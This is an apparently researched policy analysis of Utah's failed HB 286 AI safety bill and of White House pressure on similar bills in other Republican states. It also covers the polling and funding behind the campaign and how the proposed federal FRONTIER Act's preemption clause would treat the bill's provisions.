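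Opponents of the bill were less visible, perhaps because the House had already put it on hold. An opinion article in Deseret News (2026), published the same day as the memo, argued that disclosure alone might slow a company down. A developer would have to publish how a new model could harm children, activists would use the report against it, and the developer might delay or drop a useful product to protect its reputation. The risk is real, but a company could also respond by making the product safer, which was the purpose of the bill. The article asked legislators to take more time and did not mention the White House.

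Caden Rosenbaum of the Libertas Institute told Deseret News that he was surprised to see such a bill in a state that had worked so hard to attract AI companies. Chris Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, argued at the 3 March panel that people wrongly treat AI as a special case. He said that regulators leave television and streaming to parents' judgment, and that the test for any AI policy should be whether it would "empower or replace parental decision making". DeSerio thought this asked too much of families, telling Deseret News that "there is not a parent in America that can outsmart an algorithm".

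None of these critics defended the memo. Sen. Dan McCay, who welcomed the bill's failure, also addressed the bill, not the memo. A conservative could believe that HB 286 was a bad idea and that the White House should have let Utah decide that for itself.

### What the polls measured

Supporters of HB 286 often said that Utah voters were on their side. Three organizations polled those voters on AI in the winter of 2025–26. The first poll, by Public Opinion Strategies, produced the 90% figure used on the billboards and in a press release for the bill, Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*. The Institute for Family Studies reported the second in *Utah Poll* (2026). The third came from the Sutherland Institute, a conservative think tank in Salt Lake City, whose executive director presented it in *Utah & AI* (Monson, 2026).

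| Sponsor | Dates | Utah sample | Main result | Arguments against regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure AI Project and Encode | January 2026 | Not given in the press release | 90% would require AI developers to have safety protocols | Not stated |
| Institute for Family Studies | December 2025 | More than 500 voters | 63% of Republicans and 68% of Democrats support states' right to regulate AI | Three pro-AI statements, none about HB 286 |
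| Sutherland Institute | 27 January to 9 February 2026 | 1,147 voters | 80% say parents should be mainly responsible for monitoring children's AI use; 87% want some or heavy regulation of AI in business | None described |

All three polls ended before the White House sent the memo, so they show what voters thought about AI and its regulation but not how people in Utah reacted to the memo.

According to the press release's paraphrase, the question behind the 90% figure asked whether AI developers should have to adopt "safety and security protocols" that address critical risks and protect children. That idea is hard to oppose, and 76% of those polled strongly supported it. The paraphrase does not mention fines of up to $3 million, reports to a state office or the catastrophic risks that took up much of the bill, though the pollsters may have covered some of these in other questions. Deseret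 News reported that more than 90% supported every component of HB 286, but it did not print the wording. The press release's headline described the result as 90% support for "the bill".

Other results from the same poll are more informative. In one, 71% were more concerned that Utah would regulate AI too little than too much, if the question offered both worries, as the phrase "more concerned" suggests. In another, 61% opposed Trump's order against state AI laws. Since 90% favored safety protocols, at least 29% favored them without opposing the order. A Republican legislator had to think about these voters in February, because they might have sided with either the bill or the president.

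*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) describes an Institute for Family Studies survey of almost 6,200 voters, with extra respondents in Utah and five other states. The institute had campaigned against preemption, but it tried to word the questions neutrally, and some respondents complained that the survey favored the AI industry. Respondents saw five unsigned statements about AI in random order, including three from supporters of the technology. One was Sacks's call to help American companies win by "getting a lot of red tape out of the way". In Utah, 30% agreed with it, 29% disagreed, and the rest took neither side.

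More than 70% of the Utah voters polled wanted "major financial fines or penalties" for a company whose AI convinced a teenager to commit suicide, gave a terrorist instructions or shut down a power plant. The institute concluded that HB 286 would be popular, but the poll did not test that directly. The bill would have penalized a company for breaking its published plan or failing to report an incident, not for the harm itself. Voters who want to punish a company after a disaster may well support rules meant to prevent one.

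Toscano and Stone also ran an experiment on how a candidate's AI policy affects votes. They told each respondent about one hypothetical candidate, randomly varying the candidate's party and position. The candidate might support making AI companies liable for harm to children, federal preemption of state AI laws, or faster permits for power plants that serve data centers. In the states Trump won most heavily, Republican candidates who backed preemption lost support among Trump voters as well as Democrats. Random assignment makes this better evidence than an ordinary poll question, though the researchers advised taking people's predictions about their own votes "with a grain of salt".

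The institute's Deseret News article went further and told Utah legislators that Trump voters in their state preferred candidates who held AI companies accountable. The Utah sample was small, at about 500 people. If the researchers divided them evenly among six combinations of party and position, each group had about 85 members, and fewer than that were Trump voters. Even a simple random sample of 500 has a margin of error of about 4.4 points, so the gap between Utah's Republicans and Democrats on state regulation could also be due to chance.

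The Institute for Family Studies' earlier polls asked about nationwide preemption. In a November 2025 poll it ran with YouGov, respondents opposed Congress adding a preemption provision to "a military spending bill" by three to one. The wording gave them a second reason to object, since many people dislike unrelated measures in defense bills.

Opponents of HB 286 could find more support in the Sutherland poll. Deseret News reported that only 8% of voters thought technology companies should be mainly responsible for monitoring a child's use of AI, and only 3% chose the state government. Monson concluded that voters wanted general guidelines that let parents, schools and companies protect children in their own ways, not "intrusive, far-reaching laws". But 73% to 87% of voters supported some regulation of AI in every area the poll covered except family life. Voters put the main responsibility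 for protecting children's data on technology companies, and parents surveyed gave those companies more responsibility for blocking harmful content than voters as a whole did.

Monson's conclusion is not clearly an argument against HB 286. The bill would have let companies write their own child protection plans, and parents could have used the published plans when choosing what their children used. A voter could think that parents should supervise their children's use of a chatbot and still want its maker to disclose the risks, but the poll had no question about holding both views.

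National polls taken after the memo also found support for a government role in AI, but the party figures depended heavily on the question. In a Quinnipiac poll from March, about nine in ten Democrats and six in ten Republicans wanted the government more involved in AI, according to AP. NPR cited Vanderbilt University polling in which more Republicans than Democrats favored regulating it. Together with the Utah surveys, these polls make it very likely that most Utah voters wanted some AI regulation. It is unknown how many would have backed HB 286 after hearing the case against it or learning that the White House opposed it.

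### Who paid for the campaign

The 90% figure came from a poll commissioned by two groups that wanted the bill to pass: Secure AI Project, which had helped shape HB 286, and Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation. Deseret News had named them as the sponsors in January. The press release quoted officials from both groups in support of the bill but attributed the result only to "a recent statewide survey". McKay's billboard and the former congressional committee member's article repeated the same poll's figure without giving a source.

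The Washington Examiner's *Organizations with strong ties to the Left influenced AI policy* described the rest of their work in Utah. On 14 January, six days before the session opened, Encode gave $10,000 to Fiefia's campaign. It later paid for the mass text messages, which cited the poll and urged voters to press their representatives to support HB 286. Secure AI Project hired Greg Curtis, a Republican former speaker of the Utah House, and a local official as lobbyists, and some of its own staff also registered to lobby. Any flood of messages that legislators received from voters was therefore partly the result of a professional campaign.

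The Examiner also argued that the two groups belonged to the political left. It cited Encode's funding, including $125,000 in 2024 from Hopelab, part of the liberal billionaire Pierre Omidyar's philanthropic network, and $100,000 from the Heising-Simons Foundation. It also treated pronouns on Encode employees' LinkedIn pages as a sign of their politics, though the pronouns are irrelevant to the bill. Its evidence about Secure AI Project was weaker. Two of the group's leaders had worked for the main philanthropic organization of Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and Democratic donor, but the article did not identify a grant from him.

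Both groups told the Examiner that they worked with both parties. Adam Billen of Encode pointed out that it had supported Sen. Ted Cruz and the Trump administration on the Take It Down Act, a federal law against nonconsensual sexual deepfakes. Scott Wisor of Secure AI Project said that 91% of Republicans and 91% of Democrats supported HB 286, a figure that again came from polling the groups had paid for.

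Their sponsorship is a good reason to discount the 90% figure, especially without the full questionnaire. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that Utahns wanted AI regulation, because the Sutherland Institute also found broad support, and its director drew conclusions that suited the bill's critics. The donation also doesn't explain why Fiefia took up the cause. He did not respond to the Examiner, but he had been organizing Utah legislators against federal limits on state AI laws since 2025, well before Encode donated.

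## The same pressure in other Republican states

In 2026, the White House worked against AI bills in at least six Republican-led states, including Utah, Florida, Nebraska, Tennessee, Missouri and Louisiana. The Wall Street Journal counted them in late April, according to PYMNTS's *White House Pressures GOP-led States to Back Off AI Regulations* (2026). The Office of Intergovernmental Affairs, which had sent the Utah memo, did part of the lobbying.

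The true number may be higher, because the count covers only cases that someone described to a reporter, often anonymously. It would miss a sponsor who quietly dropped a bill after a call from Washington. Some of the anonymous sources seem to have been well informed. In February, people familiar with the matter told The Daily Signal they feared the White House would turn to Tennessee and Nebraska next, and it later turned to both states.

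| State and measure | Reported contact | What the White House reportedly wanted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, AI Bill of Rights | House speaker and his staff, February | Opposition to the bill | Senate passed it twice; House never took it up |
| Tennessee, SB 2171 | Call about the bill, 7 April | Removal of some provisions | Back to committee on 15 April; died |
| Nebraska, LB 1083 | Legislators and the governor's office | Changes to the bill | Narrowed to chatbots; died on 17 April |
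| Missouri, AI liability bill | Call between the sponsor and a White House official | Narrower scope, lower penalties | Blocked as of late April |
| Louisiana, about 20 AI bills | Two calls with the Senate president | A pause | Sponsors shelved at least seven; some others advanced |

### A Florida speaker who already agreed

Florida Gov. Ron DeSantis's AI Bill of Rights would have given parents controls over their children's use of AI, stopped AI companies from using people's likenesses without permission and kept Chinese AI tools out of state offices. On 23 February, The Daily Signal's *White House Takes Stand Against DeSantis AI Bill* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the White House had contacted House Speaker Daniel Perez and his staff about opposing the bill. The Florida Senate passed it the following week, but Perez told reporters that he would not bring it up and that he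 shared the White House's view of state AI laws, according to Axios.

DeSantis then put AI on the agenda of a special session. On 28 April the Senate passed the bill again, almost unanimously. Perez again refused to take it up, saying that no House member had filed a bill on the subject before the session began. The bill's Senate sponsor, Jason Brodeur, called it "probably dead" for the time being (Mitchell, 2026, *Florida Speaker Kills DeSantis AI Safeguards Bill*).

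The White House probably had little influence on this. A source close to the House leadership told Mitchell that Perez already opposed the bill because he thought the federal government should lead on AI. Orlando Weekly noted that he and DeSantis had also feuded often. Leading the Future, a political committee that Mitchell links to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, endorsed Perez a week before the special session, but he had refused to move the bill well before that. The White House may have made his refusal easier to defend, or made him surer of a decision he would have made anyway.

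Florida does resemble Utah in that each state's bill had strong support in the only votes legislators took on it, and House leaders could stop it without asking their members to vote no.

### Two transparency bills that shrank and still died

Tennessee's SB 2171 closely resembled HB 286. As introduced, it required the same two kinds of plan and used the same thresholds for both large frontier developers and covered chatbots, according to BillTrack50's *TN SB2171* (2026). The main difference was that its child safety duties applied to any chatbot provider with at least $25 million in annual revenue, which would have included companion chatbot firms that HB 286 missed.

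The bills were probably alike because Secure AI Project, the advocacy group that helped shape the Utah bill, also promoted the ones in Tennessee and Nebraska. Its analyst Andrew Doris spoke for the Nebraska bill at its hearing and presented the Tennessee bill to that state's AI advisory council. Officials in Washington may have seen the three bills as one campaign to spread California's rules through Republican states.

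On 24 March Sen. Ken Yager defended the full Tennessee bill before one committee, calling it "dear to my heart", according to MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws*. Two weeks later, after the White House called, he asked another committee to cut it back. The last Senate amendment to receive a vote removed the public safety plan, the reports on critical safety incidents, the other duties on frontier developers and the related penalties, according to the law firm Baker Donelson's *The 114th Tennessee General Assembly Adjourns Sine Die* (2026). Large chatbot platforms would still have had to publish and follow child safety plans, disclose risk assessments before adding new models, report incidents involving children to the attorney general and avoid misleading statements about child safety.

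StateScoop's *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback* (2026) describes milder changes, with the bill keeping its frontier developer rules but defining catastrophic risk more narrowly. Legislators had filed several amendments by then, so the article may describe a different version. Yager's statement that the bill covered "only chatbots" supports Baker Donelson's account.

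The bill did not pass, despite the changes. On 15 April the Senate sent it back to the Commerce and Labor Committee. The next day the House passed its version 94 to 0, as LegiScan's *TN HB1898* (2026) records. But by then every legislative committee except Finance had closed for the year, according to state senator Kerry Roberts' newsletter, *April 16, 2026 Legislative Update* (2026). The legislature adjourned on 23 April without a Senate vote on passage.

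Nobody has reported that the White House asked the Senate to send the bill back, and it would have been odd for it to request an amendment on 7 April and then block the amended bill eight days later. Industry and its allies are more likely to have done so. On 10 April, Mann (2026) wrote in *HB 1898*, for the Computer & Communications Industry Association, that the House version was not "adequately tailored" to protecting young people. Three days later CCAGW (2026), a group that campaigns against government waste, urged House members to reject it. According to The Center Square's *School choice, immigration bills mark session's last day*, Rep. Jason Zachary accused senators that day of giving in to lobbyists by reducing another AI bill to a study, which a senator denied. That dispute was not about SB 2171, but it shows that some House members suspected lobbyists more than Washington.

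In Nebraska, Sen. Tanya Storer told a committee in February that her bill, LB 1083, took a "light approach" and complied with Trump's December order because the order let states protect minors, the Nebraska Legislature reported. The committee approved it 7 to 0 with one member absent. The state attorney general's office spoke in favor and nobody testified against it, according to the committee statement. The bill met less early opposition than HB 286 did in Utah, where two opponents spoke.

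Storer made LB 1083 her priority bill, and on 24 March it went to the floor with a committee amendment. LegiScan's *NE LB1083* (2026) shows no floor vote before the legislature postponed the bill indefinitely on 17 April. Axios had reported that legislators narrowed the bill to chatbots after talks with the White House. The Journal found that Storer then abandoned it, and that staff in Gov. Jim Pillen's office had indicated, after their own discussions with the White House, that federal broadband money mattered more than regulating AI. Storer said she was "disappointed that states are being told to wait".

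On the day the LB 1083 amendment appeared, legislators added another chatbot measure, the Conversational Artificial Intelligence Safety Act, to a farm data privacy bill. The combined bill passed 49 to 0 in April and became law, according to LegiScan's *NE LB525* (2026). Google and the Omaha chamber of commerce had supported the chatbot measure at its hearing, according to a Nebraska Legislature (2026) committee statement. A version of LB 1083 limited to chatbots would have partly overlapped with that measure and had less industry support, which may have made LB 1083 easier for Storer to give up.

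Similarly, in Tennessee, SB 2171 failed at the same time as a separate chatbot bill sponsored by a Democrat passed the Senate 31 to 0 and the House 90 to 0, according to PolicyRisk's *Tennessee SB 1700* (2026).

### Broadband money in Missouri and Louisiana

Unlike HB 286, Republican Sen. Joe Nicola's bill in Missouri would have made the owner or operator of an AI system responsible for the harm it caused, denied AI legal personhood and banned harmful deepfake videos. When Nicola brought it up for debate, two fellow Republicans delayed it because they feared Missouri would lose broadband money under Trump's order. Nicola replied that Texas had passed AI protections without losing broadband money.

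*White House Pressures Lawmakers in Missouri, Tennessee on AI Safeguard Bills* (Mitchell, 2026) includes Nicola's account of what followed, the most detailed that any sponsor has given on the record. Mitchell first reports that the White House called lawmakers in both states, but Nicola said he called Alex Meyer, the White House director of intergovernmental affairs, to argue for his bill. Meyer told him that it was too broad, that some penalties were "a bit steep" and that the limits on developers could hinder innovation. Nicola disagreed but started on an eleventh version. He also said he had been promised a conference call with the White House's AI policy staff, which had not happened a week later.

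Reports differ on how much money Missouri could have lost. Mitchell's article gives almost $90 million, MultiState gives $900 million, and PYMNTS gives nearly $1 billion. The smallest figure is probably missing a zero. By late April, Nicola's colleagues had blocked the bill, and he told the Journal he was offended that the president would threaten to withhold funds.

In Louisiana, fear of losing the money stopped more bills. Legislators had filed nearly 20 AI bills, and at the end of March six sponsors confirmed they were shelving seven of them, according to Louisiana Illuminator's *Louisiana scraps some, but not all, AI proposals after Trump threats* (2026). The shelved bills included limits on AI in health insurance decisions and on chatbots' interactions with children. Senate President Cameron Henry said he had spoken with the White House twice by phone. Several sponsors said the office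 of Gov. Jeff Landry, a Republican, had asked them to withdraw their bills, but Landry's spokeswoman would not confirm this. Broadband Breakfast's *Louisiana AI Bills Halted After Trump White House Threatens BEAD Funding* (2026) reported that Rep. Vincent Cox, a Republican, had learned of the administration's opposition from Landry. Cox gave up two bills, saying his rural parishes needed broadband.

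Cox may have feared a larger loss than the order threatened. Only the leftover part of Louisiana's roughly $800 million was at risk, and states could hope to spend it on things like telehealth and digital skills training, as The Center Square (2026) explained. Nicola's colleagues also seem to have assumed a larger loss when they worried about rural internet access. The federal guidance was still missing, so legislators could not easily check their fears, and they had some reason to doubt that the administration would limit itself to what the order said.

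AP blamed administration resistance for the stalled bills in both states, but in Louisiana that is only part of the explanation. Rep. Josh Carlson, the Republican sponsor of a state AI bill of rights, told The Center Square that his trouble came from business groups. In a memo opposing the health insurance bill, the Louisiana Association of Business and Industry complained of compliance costs and also mentioned the broadband money. The bill's Democratic sponsor, Sen. Jay Luneau, promised the association amendments but later shelved the bill, citing the money. Because the association used the president's order in its own argument, business opposition and administration pressure cannot be neatly separated.

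Some AI bills still advanced in Louisiana. Bills against AI-generated sexual images of children passed the state House or Senate unanimously. By mid-June the legislature had also sent Governor Landry bills requiring disclosure when people deal with chatbots or when AI transcribes medical visits, according to Ungovr (2026), a legal reference site.

Virginia shows that the order could affect legislators without a call or a memo. Democrats there shelved AI bills partly for fear of losing broadband money, Pluribus News reported, and no White House contact with them is known. They had no party loyalty to Trump and no reason to fear his opposition in a primary. In 2025, a California Democrat had withdrawn a bill requiring $15 internet plans because it might have cost the state $1.86 billion from the same program.

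### What the amendments suggest about "unfixable"

In February the White House rejected HB 286 outright and reportedly asked Perez to oppose the Florida bill. In March and April it was getting bills narrowed in Nebraska and Tennessee, and Meyer gave the sponsor of a Missouri bill specific criticisms.

The Tennessee cuts are the best clue to what the White House disliked in HB 286, because the two bills started out very similar. The same cuts in Utah would have left mainly the child protection rules. MultiState saw this pattern across the states, with the administration blocking California-style safety rules for frontier models but letting rules for companion chatbots go ahead.

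In March the technology trade group NetChoice had asked Tennessee legislators to go further. In testimony for the group, Bos (2026) called the frontier developer duties "squarely AI development regulation", which the White House's new framework said states should not attempt. NetChoice also objected to the child safety plans, arguing that they applied only to certain chatbot operators and so were not the "generally applicable" child protection laws the framework would spare. The cuts in the amendment that Yager credited to the White House were in line with the first argument but not the second. If officials chose those cuts, they were willing to accept more state regulation than NetChoice was.

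So the frontier developer rules were probably the main obstacle in Utah, and removing them could have fixed HB 286. Florida makes this less certain, because the White House reportedly opposed the bill there even though the provisions in news reports were mostly about consumers and children. The known amendments also all came after the administration published its March framework, and in February officials may not yet have decided which state rules they could accept.

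None of the three Republican bills modeled on California's law survived the spring, whether the White House refused to negotiate or asked for cuts. Even the narrowed bills in Tennessee and Nebraska died, so Fiefia might have gained little from a better offer. The chatbot measures that passed in those two states were separate bills.

### Ordinary contact or coercion

A White House official told the Journal that the administration's calls were routine coordination. A source familiar with the talks in Nebraska and Tennessee told Axios that the bills came up in "broader conversations" with state officials about the president's priorities. In a statement to Axios and The Daily Signal, a White House official said the administration was "eager to work with partners" who would help carry out its framework.

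Some legislators disagreed. One Republican, whom Axios did not name, complained of "unelected bureaucrats weighing in on issues they shouldn't be". By late April Fiefia was using the same phrase, "unelected bureaucrats", on the record, in a much sharper tone than he had taken in February. The Journal attributed its account of the calls in Florida and Utah to lawmakers and lobbyists, according to QOSHE's *Trump Is Correct* (2026), which reprints a defense of the administration's position. Both groups had a stake in how the calls looked.

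The recorded details of the calls are mostly mild. Nicola described an official who took his call and objected to parts of his bill, and he did not say that Meyer had mentioned money. Yager told his colleagues where his amendment came from and did not complain. But because of the December order's funding condition, a legislator might worry about losing broadband money even if an official discussed only penalties and definitions.

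The calls also changed how some Republicans planned their bills. In Ohio, Rep. Thad Claggett, who had signed the March letter to Trump, told Axios that he would ask for the White House's views on his bill against legal personhood for AI, but only once the bill was ready. Henry, who had agreed to pause Louisiana's bills at the administration's request, wanted Congress to act soon. "We can't sit around and wait forever," he told the Journal.

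## The sponsor's election and the federal bills that followed

By late April Fiefia was running for the Utah Senate against Dan McCay, who had welcomed the failure of HB 286. Fiefia won the Republican primary on 23 June by 69.5% to 30.5%, Broadband Breakfast reported, and by late November he was senator-elect for District 18. Meanwhile, members of Congress were drafting federal rules that resembled HB 286 and would stop states from passing much of what that bill contained.

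### What the primary shows

Fiefia made AI regulation a centerpiece of his campaign, according to an AP report in The Journal, a Colorado newspaper. The Republicans he met in April had other concerns, including water supplies, fraud by illegal immigrants and chemtrail conspiracy theories. Fiefia wanted to start with AI, and conceded that it might sound like "all you talk about".

The primary was therefore about more than HB 286. McCay was a sitting senator with a record on many other subjects. Fiefia was already a state representative and had sponsored another technology law, the Utah Digital Choice Act of 2025, which requires social media companies to let users take their data to rival services. Without a survey of voters, nobody can say how much the AI issue contributed to the 39-point margin. Broadband Breakfast's account of the race does not mention Trump taking a side. If he stayed out,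 voters could choose either candidate without defying the president.

National AI money went mainly to races other than Fiefia's. Public First, which has ties to Anthropic, and Leading the Future, which has ties to OpenAI, put a combined $1.3 million into Utah's congressional primaries, according to KSL's *The national AI policy showdown is being decided in Utah's backyard* (2026). Fiefia's campaign received the $10,000 from Encode.

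The result is evidence against a fear Republican legislators may have had in February, that they would lose their seats if they defied the White House over this bill. Fiefia had defied it more openly than any of his Utah colleagues, and he won easily. His win also fits the survey experiment by the Institute for Family Studies, in which Republican candidates who backed preemption lost support among Trump voters. But the result in one district doesn't show what would happen to a legislator in a closer race, or to one whom Trump attacked by name. The vote also came more than three months after HB 286 died, too late to reassure anyone deciding what to do about the bill.

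### From the March framework to a three-year freeze

In its framework of 20 March, the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development but to leave their general child protection laws in place. It also said states should not unduly burden lawful uses of AI, but it did not endorse blanket preemption, as Biometric Update noted. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026) reported that the technology industry and venture capitalists praised the framework, while legislators in states with leading AI laws objected. The framework would change nothing in Utah unless Congress acted on it.

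In June, US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act with four colleagues from both parties. It would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, Roll Call (2026) reported. In return, the largest developers would have faced federal reporting duties and mandatory outside audits. The draft would also have protected whistleblowers, according to a summary in *US Federal* by Samp, Tobey and colleagues at the law firm DLA Piper. State attorneys general could have enforced the federal rules alongside the US attorney general. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) compared this arrangement to the Clean Air Act.

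The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action, but found that groups representing industry, civil society and labor all opposed it. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states sent a letter opposing the three-year freeze. They warned that technology companies would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court", according to Broadband Breakfast. Fiefia signed the letter a week before his primary, though he had not signed the March letter to Trump.

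HB 286 shows why the signers were worried. Its child protection plan dealt with chatbots already on the market, but companies would also have had to publish a risk assessment before using a new model in a chatbot. A company's lawyers could have argued that this requirement regulated AI development, and Utah would have had to defend it in court.

### How the FRONTIER Act would treat HB 286

Obernolte and Trahan reworked the draft over seven weeks and narrowed its preemption of state law, according to a statement from Trahan published by Capitol Releases. Obernolte introduced the new version on 23 July as H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as HB 286 and defines catastrophic risk similarly.

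Section 9(b) would forbid states to "adopt or enforce" any law imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. Section 9(c) would let states keep general laws that do not target AI developers, rules for businesses and people who use AI, rules for the state's own use of AI, and requirements "specifically relating to the protection of minors" from harms caused by AI. The table applies the July text to the version of HB 286 that the Utah House held on its calendar.

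| Part of HB 286 | What section 9 covers | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Public safety plan | Disclosure of how a developer manages catastrophic risks | Barred |
| Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, including internal use | Disclosure of test results and risks to the public or a state | Barred |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | Incident reporting | Barred |
| Child protection plan and child safety summaries | Exception for minors | Allowed |
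| Reports of child safety incidents | Incident reporting, but also the exception for minors | Probably allowed |
| Ban on misleading statements | Possibly disclosure | Unclear for catastrophic risks; probably allowed for child safety |
| Protection of whistleblowers | No direct mention | Probably allowed |

Section 9 defines the first area as "disclosure", so Utah might try to save part of the public safety plan by arguing that it may still make a company write and follow a plan that nobody else sees. The argument is weak because the ban extends to obligations "with respect to" disclosure, and an unpublished plan would be of little use in a transparency law.

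The child safety rules are more likely to survive the ban, although the reporting duty depends on the exception for minors. Section 9 counts any "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" as incident reporting, whether or not the harm is catastrophic. If Alder, the invented company in the earlier example, had to tell Utah that its chatbot urged a 15-year-old to hurt himself, the ban would cover that duty. The exception would preserve it, and lists content promoting self-harm as an example. Because the exception protects individual "requirements" as well as whole laws, Alder could not easily avoid the duty by arguing that much of HB 286 had nothing to do with children.

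The whistleblower rules concern how a company treats its employees, and an employee's complaint is not a disclosure "by a developer". But section 9 covers disclosures to any "other person", so a company might object to giving anonymous complainants monthly updates about catastrophic risks. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act does not include the June draft's federal whistleblower protections, so a Utah law could fill that gap.

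What survives is close to Tennessee's SB 2171 after its sponsor cut it at the White House's suggestion, with whistleblower protection added.

### Stricter duties from Washington

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would be stricter in several ways for the companies that fought HB 286. Fiefia had dropped a mandatory outside audit from his bill before its first hearing, but the federal bill requires one every year. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, where HB 286 gave them 15 days. It also requires a new Commerce Department official to set minimum requirements for safety plans, which HB 286 left to the companies. Penalties run up to $1 million per violation for each day the violation continues.

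But the federal duties would not cover some companies. H.R. 9925 requires a developer to publish a safety plan only if it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. With $600 million in annual revenue, Alder would have needed a plan under Utah's bill. If it had spent $900 million on AI in those three years, the federal bill would not require one. Section 9 would still stop Utah from requiring a plan, because the ban protects anyone who builds an AI model.

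Utah would keep a role in enforcement. Its attorney general could opt in to receive incident reports and the quarterly summaries of risks from internal use, and could sue developers for penalties. This is hard to reconcile with the worry that HB 286 would have put sensitive reports in a state office, since as many as fifty state attorneys general could hold them under H.R. 9925. The Commerce Department could, however, make rules for sending them securely.

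### Disagreement over what states could keep

Trahan's July summary describes section 9 as "aimed at" California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law. HB 286 was modeled on SB 53, so on this reading Congress would displace the kind of law Fiefia wanted. But according to Broadband Breakfast, Trahan published another section-by-section summary on 19 November, under which more protective state laws would stand. The July text contains no such exception. The word "new" in section 9(b) might help a state that merely copied the federal duties, but would hardly help one that went further.

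Even a rule that spared stricter state laws would save little of HB 286's material on catastrophic risk, because most of it is weaker than the federal bill, H.R. 9925. The duty to publish risk summaries before releasing a model might survive, since H.R. 9925 lets developers publish at the same time as the release.

Brad Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed some of the changes since June but still objected to the preemption clause. Carson complained that it would take effect immediately, while the market for outside safety verification would take years to set up. The bill's text supports his point about timing, because developers would have at least a year after enactment to publish their first safety plans, and during that year a state could not enforce its own requirement. Carson also noted that the clause has no expiry date. The June freeze covered more laws but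 ended after three years.

His third objection was that loose drafting might block laws protecting patients and consumers. The broad wording on incidents makes this plausible. A state that required the maker of a medical AI model to report dangerous errors would be requiring a safety incident report, and no exception clearly covers adult patients. The section's heading refers to "frontier AI", so the sponsors may not intend that result, but a court would start with the words of the definition.

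In a statement from the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who cosponsored H.R. 9925, called the bill "not perfect" but a step in the right direction. He wanted something that could pass this Congress and get the president's signature. The bill has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, and its latest step was referral to two committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that 11 AI bills had cleared House committees by 17 September but none had reached the floor. H.R. 9925 will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it first.

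Senators were working on their own draft in September. It would legally require AI companies to take reasonable precautions, known as a duty of care, and let the federal government block unsafe models. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that it would also override state AI laws. For now, no federal AI statute prevents Utah from passing HB 286 again.

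### Cox and Trump in the autumn

On 14 September Gov. Cox asked Congress to set guardrails for the development of advanced AI models, according to KSL's *Utah governor calls on Congress to create 'framework' for AI safety*. He wanted mandatory safety reports and protection for whistleblowers, both of which were in HB 286. Gehrke (2026) reported in *As Trump bashes AI guardrails, Utah governor calls for whistleblower protection* that other Republican governors had joined Democrats in similar appeals.

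Cox had not publicly supported HB 286 in February, but his later appeal to Congress was not necessarily a change of mind. In February he had distinguished between building a model and selling a chatbot to children in Utah, so he could consistently ask Congress to regulate the first and leave the second to states. His appeal does weaken the claim that duties like those in HB 286 are too burdensome in themselves. By September he wanted AI developers to file safety reports, and he and Fiefia differed only on which government should require them.

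Trump responded that week by calling concerns about AI a "HOAX" and saying the only safeguard needed was a "high IQ" president, according to Gehrke. He sounded less dismissive in November. KSL's *As US pushes to 'win' AI race* reported that he said he had agreed to "joint guardrails" with China but did not specify them. Mitt Romney, a former Republican senator from Utah, complained the same week that, to stay ahead of China, the United States had rushed AI along without safeguards while selling China the chips it needed to catch up.

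Trump's softer tone in November is a poor guide to how the White House would respond to another bill like HB 286, because a president can accept an agreement with China, or even a federal safety law, and still not want states to legislate on the subject.

### Prospects for a Utah bill in 2027

Fiefia had talked in March of returning to the subject in 2027, but on 29 November Broadband Breakfast still treated it as an open question whether he would bring a frontier AI bill to the Utah Senate. It was advertising him as a speaker on a Washington panel about preemption two days later. Other AI proposals were further along, and Utah lawmakers were already planning in August to limit AI in election campaigns in the 2027 session, according to *It’s too late for the midterms* (Rikard-Bell, 2026).

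Moving to the Senate will let Fiefia introduce bills in the chamber that defeated his companion chatbot bill, HB 438. That bill fell three votes short, and replacing McCay with Fiefia would add one vote at most. Fiefia would still need a House sponsor and the cooperation of the leaders who let HB 286 lapse.

He could improve his chances by keeping the child protection plan and the whistleblower rules and leaving catastrophic risk to Congress. That version would mostly avoid section 9(b), and it would answer Speaker Schultz's complaint that HB 286 went well beyond protecting children. It would also drop the public safety plan while no federal law required one.
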